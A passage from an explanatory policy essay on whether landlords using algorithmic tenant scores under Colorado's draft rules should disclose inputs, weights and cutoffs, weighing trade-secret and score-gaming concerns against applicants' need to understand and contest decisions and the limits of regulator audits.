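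NetChoice, a technology trade association, similarly says disclosure should explain decisions without exposing systems, and it opposes any duty to reveal a model's parameters. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay reply that people can't know whether to correct their data unless they see the specific data used, and that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none. They go further than Colorado's draft by asking that the pre-use notice include the weight given to each kind of information.

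The risk of copying depends on how many scores someone can collect. A score that is a weighted sum of two inputs plus a constant has three unknown numbers, so three applicants with suitably different files could work out the formula by comparing their exact scores. A weighted sum of thirty inputs would take 31 applicants, and a model with interactions would take far more. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial online services this way, but they could send as many invented cases as they liked and get immediate answers. A rental applicant gets one score, for her own data, up to 30 days after the decision, so a competitor would find it easier to buy the software than to collect enough scores to copy it.

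Experience with credit scores also weakens the Chamber's objection. Since 2011, American lenders that refuse someone because of a credit score have had to tell them the score. FICO publishes the approximate weights of its main categories, including 35 per cent for payment history and 30 per cent for amounts owed. It keeps the formula secret and still sells its scores to most large lenders. A specialised fraud score might be easier to exploit, but a tenant score is much more like a credit score.

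The Chamber has a better case on data sources, at least in its fallback position that a deployer should have to name only the company that supplied the data directly. If that company is a credit bureau, federal law already entitles the applicant to ask it where the information came from, so she can trace the missed payment in two steps. If it is a data broker outside that law, she may learn only the broker's name.

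Under Colorado's August draft, the landlord must be able to explain the main reasons for the doubled deposit, but it might then use the trade-secret exception to refuse to share one of them. Colorado could move closer to the independent weighing in the Dun & Bradstreet case by requiring the landlord to give the applicant a usable substitute, such as "between 80 and 85" in place of 82, and to send the withheld information to the attorney general.

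### When knowing the rule helps people cheat

Applicants who know what a score measures will try to change it. Whether this is a problem depends on what they have to do.

| What the applicant learns | What she can do about it | Whether she becomes a safer tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Late rent raises her score | Pay on time | Yes |
| Large card debts raise it | Repay them, or borrow from a relative for a week to hide them | Only if she repays them |
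| A low stated income raises it | Exaggerate her income | No, but the landlord can ask for payslips |
| Typing her name in lower case raises it | Use capital letters | No |
| Being under 25 raises it | Nothing, except challenge the rule | No |

In 2020 Tobias Berg and colleagues reported that customers of a German online shop who typed their names and addresses in lower-case letters were more than twice as likely not to pay. A lender could use this clue only while customers didn't know about it. Late rent is different, because an applicant who pays rent on time to improve her score has done what the landlord wanted.

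Secrecy therefore protects the information that has least to do with a person's ability to pay. Dropping that information could make a score less accurate, which is a real drawback, but it would be hard to justify a double deposit to someone by citing her typing.

Publishing an exact cutoff also risks helping people manipulate scores to qualify. Colombia used a points score to decide which families were poor enough for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials learned the formula, a suspicious number of families began to score just below the cutoff. The pattern was stronger where local elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were involved. Officials may therefore have done more of the cheating than applicants, and keeping the formula from the public wouldn't have stopped those officials.

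The landlord could publish its cutoff of 70 with less risk if it verified the inputs. Applicants can't easily alter a credit bureau's record, and the landlord could look more closely if it saw an unusual cluster of scores at 68 and 69. Fraud detection is a harder case, because a criminal can try repeatedly, learn from each failure and abandon any identity that attracts attention. SIFMA therefore asks Colorado to confirm that deployers don't have to disclose anything that would compromise fraud prevention or checks on money laundering. This exception is reasonable for a tool that detects forged payslips, but a landlord shouldn't be able to claim it by calling its ordinary risk score a fraud check.

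### Different information for different audiences

Most of these compromises let the applicant see her own case, the regulator see everything, and the public see only totals. The EU has used this approach for the largest online platforms since October 2025, when researchers approved by a regulator gained the right to request data that the platforms don't publish.

Under such an arrangement, everyone else has to trust the people with more access, and that trust can be misplaced. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard and approved its accounts for years. When the Financial Times reported suspected fraud in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. The journalists,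 helped by leaked documents and an insider, had been right about a fraud that EY missed despite its official access.

Regulators have good reasons for some secrecy. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people who work in or alongside European regulators on websites designed to mislead users. The interviewees needed both strict confidentiality during investigations and a traceable record of how they had collected their evidence. These needs are compatible if the regulator keeps its work confidential while a case is open and publishes the record afterwards.

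If a regulator inspects the tenant score and announces only that it found no violation, the applicant can't tell whether the regulator compared younger tenants with older ones or just checked that the landlord had posted a notice. The regulator could publish the questions it asked, the records it examined, the standard it applied and the results for each group, without revealing the model's parameters. A proof that keeps the scoring rule secret could also show that the landlord applied the same model to everyone, but it couldn't show that the regulator had asked the right questions about the model.

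A second examiner with different interests would be a stronger check. A tenants' association could appoint an expert who sees the same material and promises to keep it confidential, much as the publishers' experts did with the ChatGPT logs. Outsiders could also send the landlord invented applications and compare the deposits. Each extra examiner increases the risk of a leak and the cost of the inspection, so a regulator would probably reserve extra examiners for scores that affect many people. If the expert and the regulator disagreed, both could publish their conclusions, and the applicant's lawyer would know what to ask a court to examine.
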